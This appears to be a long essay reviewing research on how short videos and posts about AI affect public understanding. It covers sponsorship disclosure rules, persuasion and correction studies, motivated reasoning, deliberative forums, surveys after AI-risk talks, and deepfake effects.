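The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, explains what it expects of influencers in its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. Endorsers must disclose a connection to a seller if people wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payment is the obvious case, but free products and family ties can count too. The disclosure has to be hard to miss and easy to understand, so a line that viewers see only after expanding a video's description isn't enough. The guides are advice rather than binding rules, but the FTC can act against companies and influencers who deceive people by not disclosing a connection.

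These duties clearly apply when an AI company pays a creator to recommend its chatbot. They mostly don't apply when an advocacy group pays a creator to support chip exports or warn about extinction, because the FTC regulates commerce and has little power over genuine charities, and because the US Constitution protects political speech much more strongly than advertising.

Praise for the American AI industry is harder to classify. The guides define a "product" broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, so someone could argue that Strahle's post was an advertisement. Build American AI could answer that a post about national investment is political. The Future of Life Institute's requirement that creators disclose its support therefore probably goes further than the law.

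Viewers may learn little from even a lawful label. The word "ad" is enough on a shampoo video, because anyone can guess that the shampoo company paid. But when a video about China and AI carries the same label, viewers can't tell whether a chip company, a political fund or the government paid for it.

### Whether labels work

Viewers have to notice a label before they can use it. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people online advertisements written as articles and varied the wording and position of the label. Most participants didn't realise that they were reading advertising. They were more likely to recognise it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it appeared in the middle of the article or below it rather than at the top, where publishers often put it. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, position mattered because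 it affected whether people looked at the label.

When people do notice a label, it can change their opinions. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa, 2017) tested labels on Facebook posts from celebrities and brands. The labels made a difference only on celebrity posts, presumably because people already knew that the brand posts were advertising. People who recognised a celebrity post as an advertisement distrusted it more and were less inclined to share it.

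The doctor example recommends roughly that, but it doesn't show that people discount by the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if the estimates were high. When advisers had to disclose that they gained from high estimates, participants discounted the advice, but not enough. The advisers also exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt that warned participants could look after themselves, or because they expected participants to discount the advice. Participants' estimates were worse with disclosure than without it.

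None of these experiments used clips about AI, and judging a jar of coins is very different from judging an Instagram post about China. Still, they give sponsors and creators little reason to think that a disclosure label is enough to meet their obligations. If a creator discloses that she was paid and then exaggerates because she thinks viewers have been warned, they may end up worse informed than if she hadn't disclosed the payment.

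Patchy labelling also makes unlabelled posts look more trustworthy than they are. In the doctors example, suppose half of those who take money now label their videos. A viewer who sees an unlabelled recommendation should be 66% confident in the system, because a third of the doctors without labels still take money. If he assumes that every doctor without a label is independent, he will be 86% confident. That assumption will feel more natural as he sees more labels on other videos.

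A useful label would name the sponsor and what it paid for, in the video itself rather than in the description. A creator could say "Build American AI paid for this video and suggested the script" or "The Future of Life Institute funds this series, but I choose what to say." Each takes about four seconds to say, and the second gives viewers a claim they can hold the creator to.

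## How well audiences reason about what they are shown

An attempt count, an error range or a sponsor's name helps viewers only if they can use it. People on both sides of the argument about AI doubt that viewers can. Enthusiasts often say the public fears AI because people don't understand the technology, and those who warn about AI often say the public is too calm for the same reason. Each side expects anyone who learns more to agree with it.

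### Do people disagree because they lack facts?

Scholars of public opinion about science call this idea the deficit model. It holds that people resist a technology out of ignorance and fear, and would move closer to expert opinion if they understood the science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested it by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys asked people whether statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" were true, and what they thought of science or of particular technologies.

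After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, someone one standard deviation more knowledgeable than average was only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. A person who knew more than 84% of the public would therefore typically be more favourable than about 53% of it.

The link between quiz scores and approval was 0.14 for science in general, about zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. When the quiz asked about biology instead of general science, the link for modified food rose to about 0.07. Knowledge seems to matter a little more when it is relevant to the subject people are judging.

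Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the analysis with about 149,000 people in 144 countries. They found a similar figure for science in general, 0.158, and a positive link in every country except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was crude, because one of its three questions asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine. They also cite studies of disputed subjects in which knowledge had no effect, or a negative one, among conservatives and religious people.

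Surveys like these can't show whether knowledge changes attitudes or whether people who like science learn more about it. They also measure approval rather than accuracy. Nobody can say in advance whether knowing more about AI should make people more or less worried. Learning that engineers can't fully explain their own models may increase worry, while learning how often AI agents fail may reduce it. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a cure or a cheaper service.

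Scientists surveyed in *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions* tended to agree that "the general public has little knowledge about science", with an average rating of 4.05 on a five-point scale. They may well be right, but most people have some idea of the limits of their knowledge. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* reports a correlation of 0.47 between how well British people thought they understood science and how well they did on a test. The exception was a fairly small group who knew little but rated their understanding highly.

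### People usually move towards the evidence

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that facts almost never make disagreement worse, contrary to the theory that people twist whatever they hear to support what they already think. Republicans and Democrats start from different opinions, but when they meet the same argument, their opinions move in the same direction by roughly similar amounts.

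One of his examples used a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5%. Some participants read the article and others read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone to rate how much they favoured a flat tax, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference the article made.

| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
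| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Every group moved towards Paul's position, though the shift among Democratic professionals is small enough to be chance. "Parallel" overstates the similarity of the shifts in the first row, because Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. The article therefore left the two parties further apart even though it persuaded both.

Most effects are smaller than this. Coppock estimates that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a short summary of a scientific finding typically raises agreement by about five percentage points, and that a third to a half of this increase remains after ten days. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that the effects of articles like Paul's lasted at least a month.

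These results apply fairly directly to short content, because participants spent only minutes on each message. They show that people are open to information, but not that they weigh it well. Coppock says that Paul's article lacked strong evidence for its claims. An audience that moves a little towards whatever it sees will also move towards a misleading clip.

Corrections also work better than many people think. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on 52 political issues with over 10,100 participants and found no correction that backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections made beliefs significantly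 more accurate on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

Poynter (2016) described an earlier draft of the study, which covered 36 issues and found one case of backfire. That case again concerned Iraq's weapons, and even that result seemed to depend on how the researchers worded the correction.

The corrections in these experiments were a few sentences long, so a creator who overstated something in a clip has little reason to fear that correcting it will make matters worse. The correction probably won't change much else, though. When Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood later corrected some of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment, his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him stayed the same.

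### When a politician appears in the clip

Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which are signals about who supports what. When people hear that Republican leaders support a bill, Republicans tend to like it more and Democrats tend to like it less.

Some of his colleagues think this leaves out most of politics. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, five political scientists discussed the book online. John Sides and Eunji Kim pointed out that few political messages reach people without a group cue attached. Sides added that experiments force participants to pay attention, and that studies in natural settings probably find smaller effects.

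Others in the chat defended a milder version of the theory that people reason towards the conclusions they want. Andrew Little suggested that such motives weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it. That would explain why evidence doesn't backfire and why people's views don't converge. Jamie Druckman noted that Coppock's experiments can't rule this out because they never measured anyone's motives.

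Baxter-King et al. (2025) analysed ten experiments that directly compared cues with information, involving 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Endorsements from public figures divided people by party, put them off altogether or had no effect. When information about the disease had any effect, it moved members of both parties by similar amounts.

Bernie Sanders's interview with Claude was at a disadvantage because many viewers could decide what they thought of it when they recognized him. An unknown presenter making the same points about privacy would have reached fewer people but might have informed more Republicans.

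*AI scares and changing public beliefs* notes that opinions about AI are often weak and don't yet follow party lines, and presents climate change as a warning. As the scientific evidence on climate grew stronger, a large part of the American public became more sceptical. If public opinion on AI follows the same course, audiences will give less weight to the facts in a clip and more to who presents them.

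### How people judge a speaker

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), he, Dan Sperber and several colleagues argued that human communication could hardly have survived if listeners believed everything they heard. Listeners check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument for it makes sense, and whether the speaker is competent and means well. Even small children would rather learn a new word from someone who has named familiar objects correctly than from someone who has misnamed them.

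In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that mass persuasion usually fails. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments supports him. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. This result may not carry over to AI, because those voters already knew the candidates' parties, and most people know much less about AI than about Democrats and Republicans.

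Checking a claim against experience protects people well when the experience is relevant. A commenter on LessWrong described managers who had read that AI raises productivity, bought every employee a chatbot and raised targets to match. The tools didn't do what the managers expected, and the employees took the blame. To those employees, somebody who says AI is improving rapidly sounds like their "delusional boss".

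Those employees are reasoning sensibly from what they have seen, but they may be wrong about a newer system they haven't used. Judging claims against past experience stops people from believing nonsense, but it can also lead them to reject a surprising truth. A maker who wants to overcome this doubt honestly could show the old tool failing at a task viewers recognise, then the new one attempting it.

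Checking a speaker's motives has a different weakness, since viewers need information about those motives. A viewer as suspicious as Mercier thinks viewers are can still trust a parent on Instagram if she doesn't know that a sponsor wrote the script.

### Where reasoning goes wrong

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known pessimist. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, he and his colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented medical trial. In one version, the numbers were as follows:

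| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream still looks effective because 223 is the largest number, and about six in ten participants drew the wrong conclusion. People who were good with numbers answered correctly more often than the rest.

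Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of the rash. This time, politics affected the answers. Among people who were bad with numbers, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was 45 points. Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about guns has no effect on crime but a large effect on how her friends see her, so she benefits from using her skill to defend her side.

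The claim that numerate people are more biased is in doubt, because Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and did not find this effect. The finding that people often misread a table like this one is much less controversial.

Kahan's results can be reconciled with Wood and Porter's because the two experiments asked people to do different things. Wood and Porter gave people the answer in a correction, while Kahan gave them a table and left them to work it out. Someone who likes the first answer that comes to mind has no reason to do the division. Bias affects people's conclusions more when content leaves the hard step to them. If the table had included the two percentages, far fewer people would probably have got the answer wrong, whatever they thought about guns.

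Viewers of charts of AI progress also have to judge how the trend will continue, which is hard when growth is rapid. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend a rapidly growing series of numbers. Often, two-thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct figure. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help, nor did everyday experience of things that grow.

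Suppose an AI model can handle tasks that take people one hour, and this time horizon doubles every seven months. If the trend holds, the horizon will reach about 35 hours in three years. A viewer who sees it rise from one hour to two in the first seven months, and expects it to keep gaining an hour every seven months, will guess about six hours.

People can reason better about exponential growth with help. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast cases would multiply, and that warning them about this error improved their estimates. The simplest way for a clip to help is to show the multiplication on screen: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. Viewers would then understand what the trend implies, but they would still need to hear that it might not last, because the arithmetic can make a forecast look more certain than it is.

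A clip can also leave people thinking they understand how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. They asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets and helicopters. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how each one worked. The illusion was much weaker for facts and for procedures such as recipes, probably because people notice at once when they can't name a capital city.

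An animated explainer about language models could easily produce the same illusion, on top of the overconfidence that easy texts cause. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported a promising remedy in 2013. People who had to explain how a policy would work realised how little they knew and became more moderate. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate this with more participants, people again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but their opinions stayed just as extreme. Asking viewers to explain how an AI system works may therefore make them humbler about their knowledge without making them any less sure that AI will take their jobs.

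### What ordinary people do with more time

People reason much better when they can argue with one another. In one puzzle, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students solved the puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

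Groups have an advantage on this puzzle because the right answer is easy to defend once someone finds it. Political questions rarely have such an answer, but people's views still become less polarised when they get balanced information and time to discuss it. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling, in which a random sample of the public reads a briefing with arguments on each side, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers a survey. In 2019, he and his colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. The parties' views moved closer on five divisive issues, and participants disliked the other party less afterwards.

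In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory and Meta used this method to ask 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should treat their users. Majorities accepted that a chatbot might draw on past conversations or behave like a human, provided that users knew about it. In a second forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. According to results published in 2025, they also supported agents that remember what users have told them, as long as users can see and control what the agents remember. That year, the laboratory also announced a forum on agents with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

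These answers are sensible and more specific than "AI is good" or "AI is bad". People who had never designed a chatbot worked out the conditions under which they would accept one. But the companies' interests helped determine what the forums discussed. A company that has already decided to build a chatbot needs to know how it should use its memory, but a participant who wondered whether anyone should be building more powerful AI had little chance to say so.

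In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium held a forum with a broader subject and no AI company behind it. Sixty randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI.

None of this shows that people would judge a one-minute clip equally well. A weekend with 16 hours of sessions is almost a thousand times as long. People who give up a weekend to talk about policy are likely to be more patient than the average person scrolling a feed, even if the organisers invited them at random. Sides, who considers deliberation promising, concedes that it is hard to scale. He also thinks researchers should separate the effect of the information from the effect of the discussion, because a clip can provide only the information.

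The forums are evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't understand AI well enough to have a useful opinion about it. People's difficulty with clips comes at least partly from the information the clips provide.

### Respect and attention

There is also a moral reason to treat viewers as able to reason. Someone who hides a fact because viewers might draw the wrong conclusion from it takes part of the decision away from them, and assumes he knows which conclusion is wrong.

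A commenter on LessWrong made a version of this argument in 2019, in a debate about how openly to discuss the danger from AI. The commenter asked how anyone who thinks other people can't process arguments explains their own ability to do so. Most people who worry about AI began to worry after hearing an argument and thinking about it, and it would be odd if they were the only people able to change their minds this way.

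The commenter distinguished between giving people information to think with and trying to control what they conclude. One sign of the latter is a method that would work equally well for any conclusion. For example, leaving out a true point because it would annoy people who care about climate change might persuade more of them to worry about superintelligence, but the same technique would also sell Coke to loyal Pepsi drinkers.

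This is a good answer to contempt for the public, but the commenter was thinking of readers who would follow a long essay and its links. When asked about people who would react badly to an argument, the commenter replied that they didn't matter, because nobody was planning to solve the problem by lobbying Congress. In 2024, someone replied that lobbying Congress was now part of the plan. Once laws depend on people who will never read a long essay, those people matter a great deal. They have at least as strong a claim to honest reasons as the essay's readers do, since they will have to live under those laws.

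Others in the debate argued on practical grounds that a speaker with a large audience can't see who has misunderstood her and can't explain again, so she may sensibly keep some things for smaller groups. One of them took roughly the position that Stephen John's argument implies: a speaker may leave something out because people would misunderstand it, but not because they would understand it and then oppose her policy.

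Thane Ruthenis, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), tells advocates to stop trying to win over researchers and officials and turn to the general public. At one point, Ruthenis crosses out "convince" and replaces it with "inform". Ruthenis says most people think of AI as a chatbot, often the free version of ChatGPT, and assume that programmers wrote all of it by hand and can see how it works. According to Ruthenis, they have also never considered what might happen if AI speeds up AI research.

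The second of those is an important misunderstanding, and a clip could correct it in 30 seconds. But Ruthenis wants people to know these things because he expects that they will then pressure the government. An advocate with that aim has no reason to mention that agents still fail at many research tasks, though a viewer trying to judge the danger would want to know that too. Changing "convince" to "inform" matters only if the choice of facts also changes.

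Ruthenis also believes that the first attempt to persuade someone matters most, because people who have heard and rejected an argument are harder to persuade later. He expects that only a catastrophe would change experts' minds, which is surely too pessimistic. A reader objected that machine learning researchers change their minds about these questions all the time, and the policy professionals in Coppock's study also changed their views, though less than other people did.

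A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had proposed a way to reach the public without teaching it any technical detail. The proposal responds to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who feared that mass outreach would succeed only by spreading false beliefs that happened to make people cautious. The contributor's argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans.
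2. Leading experts disagree about whether this is safe.
3. If we slow down unnecessarily, we lose some time, but if we go ahead wrongly, everyone could die.
4. So it is reasonable to want a halt until somebody understands the problem better, even if you don't understand it yourself.

A viewer can check the first two steps in a few minutes by reading what the companies and the experts say, so this message is much more respectful than a frightening percentage from a chatbot. The third step needs more scrutiny because a delay might also lead to deaths, if AI would have helped to cure diseases, and people could use the same reasoning to stop any technology that some expert considers catastrophic. The likelihood of the catastrophe therefore still matters, even though the argument was meant to let viewers avoid that question.

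The contributor also suggests ending with a statement that the danger remains even if a minor detail turns out to be wrong. That is fair if the detail really is minor, but it also encourages viewers in advance to ignore any mistakes they find.

Defenders of strategic framing will say that all this ignores how attention works, and good evidence supports them. In 1981, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a difficult final exam. Students who thought it would begin the following year were persuaded mainly by good arguments. Students who thought it would begin in ten years paid more attention to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class. Someone who thinks AI won't affect her for a decade is in the same position as the second group.

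More recently, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans true and false news headlines. People asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Others were asked only whether they would share the headlines, and they chose true ones just six points more often. Most people could tell true headlines from false ones, but they weren't thinking about accuracy when deciding what to share.

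This supports half of the objection, since a maker can't assume that viewers will use an ability just because they have it. But the students and the headline readers reasoned well when something prompted them to, so inattention doesn't prove that the public can't handle evidence. A prompt such as "How would you know if this were faked?" takes up only two seconds of a clip.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* similarly advises treating people with respect in conversation and giving them time to go away and think before they decide. It expresses amazement at how easily laypeople accept that AI could threaten humanity and how hard it is to convince experts, and suggests that the experts may be protecting their field or a comfortable view of the world. Some may be, but laypeople may also agree more easily because they haven't heard the counterarguments. An advocate who respects them would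 mention the strongest counterargument before asking for a signature.

### What a clip lets people check

Suppose an advertisement says that a program detects 90% of essays written by AI and wrongly flags only 9% of other essays. Most people will conclude that a student whose essay it flags almost certainly cheated. Now suppose the advertisement says that 10 in every 1,000 essays are by AI, and that the program flags nine of those and 89 of the other 990. Only nine of the 98 flagged students cheated. Both versions describe the same program, but nearly anyone can see from the second that a flagged student is probably innocent.

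Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer tested this difference on 48 doctors in 1998, using medical tests instead of essays. The doctors gave the right answer 10% of the time when the information came as percentages and 46% of the time when it came as numbers of patients. Their ability to reason was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the format, though more than half of their answers were still wrong with the better one.

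How well viewers can judge a demonstration also depends on the task. Nearly everyone watching a video of an AI system proving a theorem in algebraic geometry has to rely on the presenter. If the system writes a letter disputing a parking fine, most viewers can judge the letter for themselves. A nurse can judge a summary of a patient's notes, and a Polish speaker can judge a translation into Polish. If a maker picks a task her followers know well, the video will be somewhat less spectacular, but they can catch her mistakes.

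A few viewers can check a clip for everyone else. If 500,000 people watch a clip that gives the exact prompt and the model's name, and one in 1,000 tries the prompt, that makes 500 tests. A system that works half the time will fail for about 250 of those people, and some of them will complain in the comments. This works only if the public can use the system and the clip's maker leaves the complaints visible.

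A viewer can't test the claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. She can only ask who is making the estimate, what they know that she doesn't, and how many people with the same knowledge disagree. Content creators who use such a number could answer these questions in the next sentence.

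## What exposure does to beliefs, trust and behaviour

When researchers show people content about AI and then question them, opinions usually move towards the message. It is much harder to find out whether the content convinced anyone, whether the change lasted, and whether it left people better informed.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book on extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for another 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' views before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely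 unimpeded.

About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how much more worried the typical respondent became, since 61% gave the same answer both times. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumped a whole range once enough people near the middle had moved up. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

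Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have known the fewest counterarguments.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the before-and-after comparison leaves out any who left early because the talk annoyed them.

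Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift, which means the result is 3,734 times more likely if people had a general tendency to go up than if each change were a coin flip, so luck is a very poor explanation. But an audience that raised its answers out of politeness would produce the same ratio as one that had heard a good argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces the pressure to be polite without removing it. A control group that heard a talk on another subject would have helped a little to distinguish politeness from persuasion, and a second survey a month later would have helped more.

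### Guessing the right answer

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video about the danger from AI. Before and after, participants ranked the events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

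Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher than before or included it in their ranking for the first time, with an average of 40%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Much of the range from 26% to 64% could be luck, so it may not show which items work best. If all ten items had the same true rate of 40%, the best and worst of ten groups of 50 would typically land near 51% and 29%. The measure also counts people who moved AI up in their ranking of catastrophes without subtracting those who moved it down. Someone who ranks half a dozen catastrophes twice in ten minutes may well give two different orders by chance, and some of those changes are counted as awareness. Estimating how many would require a group that answered twice and watched nothing in between.

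Participants could easily guess what Georgiadis hoped to find, because they answered a question about extinction, watched a video about AI causing it, and then answered the same question again. The aim was even more obvious in a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts each about catastrophic risk and asked how the reading had affected their concern. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said their concern had increased.

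People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and participants could easily tell that "more concerned" was the helpful answer. Wilson also cites a medium effect size to confirm that short texts shift concern. But that figure measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Every participant read one of the texts, so Wilson has no figure for the effect of reading one compared with reading none.

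The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did have a control group, and they found a much smaller effect. In March 2024, they gave some Americans a short account of experts predicting that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Others got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment* gives the sample as 2,440 adults and says most didn't change their minds about what the government should do, either.

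A vivid clip might have more effect than a bare date in a paragraph. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act, messages about jobs did best. People may find these messages compelling because they already believe them, in which case hearing them again would change little.

More evidence should come from trials that researchers have registered in advance. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* describes a plan to randomly assign 3,500 to 4,000 people to different information about AI or to a control group. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which a Cornell ethics board approved in June 2026, describes a plan for 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

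### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics of the safety movement accept that warnings about extinction change minds, and object to them for that reason. They argue that people can worry about only so much, and that fear of a speculative catastrophe distracts them from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in the first half of 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. One group read five headlines and opening lines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the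 texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group. The earlier figures in the first two rows come from the February experiment, and those in the other rows come from the May experiment.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
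| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |

Hoes and Gilardi used a stricter significance threshold because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing 69 effects that don't exist would still produce three or four "significant" results by chance. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42, just missed that threshold and then did not reappear in a larger sample. The reported probabilities suggest that the June results in the last two rows would be hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

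Participants who guessed the study's purpose might have inflated the first row, since the aim of the next question is obvious to anyone who has just read five headlines about catastrophe. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the rest of the table, because few people would suspect that the researchers were testing whether the headlines made them care less about bias.

In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. The headlines added a worry without changing which one came first.

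That is good evidence that individuals don't run out of concern in a single sitting, but it is weak evidence about the effect of seeing one subject fill a feed for months, and weaker still about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence has no time left for biased hiring software.

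### Seeing it happen

Georgiadis's videos raised people's estimates more than her articles did. But the videos and articles had different speakers and arguments, so the comparison can't show that the video format caused the difference.

In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared political video clips with transcripts of the same clips. Their two experiments had 7,609 American participants and used 72 clips. For each clip, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read the transcript or get neither. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript. Video had a much smaller advantage over text in changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

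Most of the debate about persuasive video concerns attitudes, on which the medium seems to have little effect. But a demonstration of an AI system is meant to show that the system did something. Video helped most in convincing people that an event happened, so demonstrations, including faked ones, probably gain more from the format than arguments do. Experiments may also understate video's advantage, because they give the transcript to people who would never have stopped scrolling to read it.

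In the autumn of 2020, researchers showed faked political scandals in different formats to a representative sample of 5,724 people. Deepfakes (realistic computer-generated videos of people saying or doing things they never did) fooled participants no more than other fake news did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The deepfakes did make participants dislike the politician more, about as much as an attack advertisement would. AI video has improved a great deal since 2020, so the results may be different now.

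One later experiment followed people for a week. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* reports that the damage to a politician's reputation had mostly faded by the end. Among Americans, a second viewing increased the damage but did not make the false claims more believable.

### Doubting what is real

Viewers of a clip such as Ruairi Robinson's rooftop fight learn that convincing video is now cheap to make. This is true and useful to know, but it also gives them a reason to doubt the next genuine recording they see.

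Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested for this effect using a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. They showed a representative sample of 2,005 people in the United Kingdom either the full video, which reveals that it is fake, or a version with that part cut out. They asked whether Obama had ever said such a thing. About one person in six believed he had, and about a third didn't know. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

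Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, predict a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. Their experiment supports the first link better than the others. It randomly assigned which video people saw but not whether they felt uncertain, so people who already distrusted the news may have been readier to say that they didn't know. Participants also answered right after watching, so the experiment didn't measure how long the doubt lasted.

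*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments on warning people about deepfakes. Participants who read a general warning got no better at telling fake political videos from real ones, but they became more likely to call any video fake, including the real ones.

The harm from warning people about fake videos depends on how common the fakes are. Suppose 5 out of 100 political videos in someone's feed are fake, and a warning makes her 10 percentage points more likely to reject any video she sees. On average, she would reject 0.5 more fakes and 9.5 more real videos, or 19 real videos for every extra fake. That added doubt about real videos would help politicians caught on camera.

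Warnings needn't be this blunt. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. They may have helped because they taught viewers what to look for, which a bare warning that fakes exist doesn't do. A fair test of any warning also has to include real videos and count the ones people wrongly reject, because a viewer who called everything fake would catch every deepfake.

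For creators who explain AI, this is a reason not to end a clip with "you can't trust anything you see any more". It is safer to tell viewers how to check, for instance by looking for the original recording or other footage of the same event.

### What producers count

Few people who make these videos run experiments. They count what their platforms report, and the most ambitious attempt to turn those numbers into a measure of impact is the post by Chen and Abramovitch about AI safety YouTubers, subtitled *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* after a well-known charity evaluator. Its unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

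> views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost

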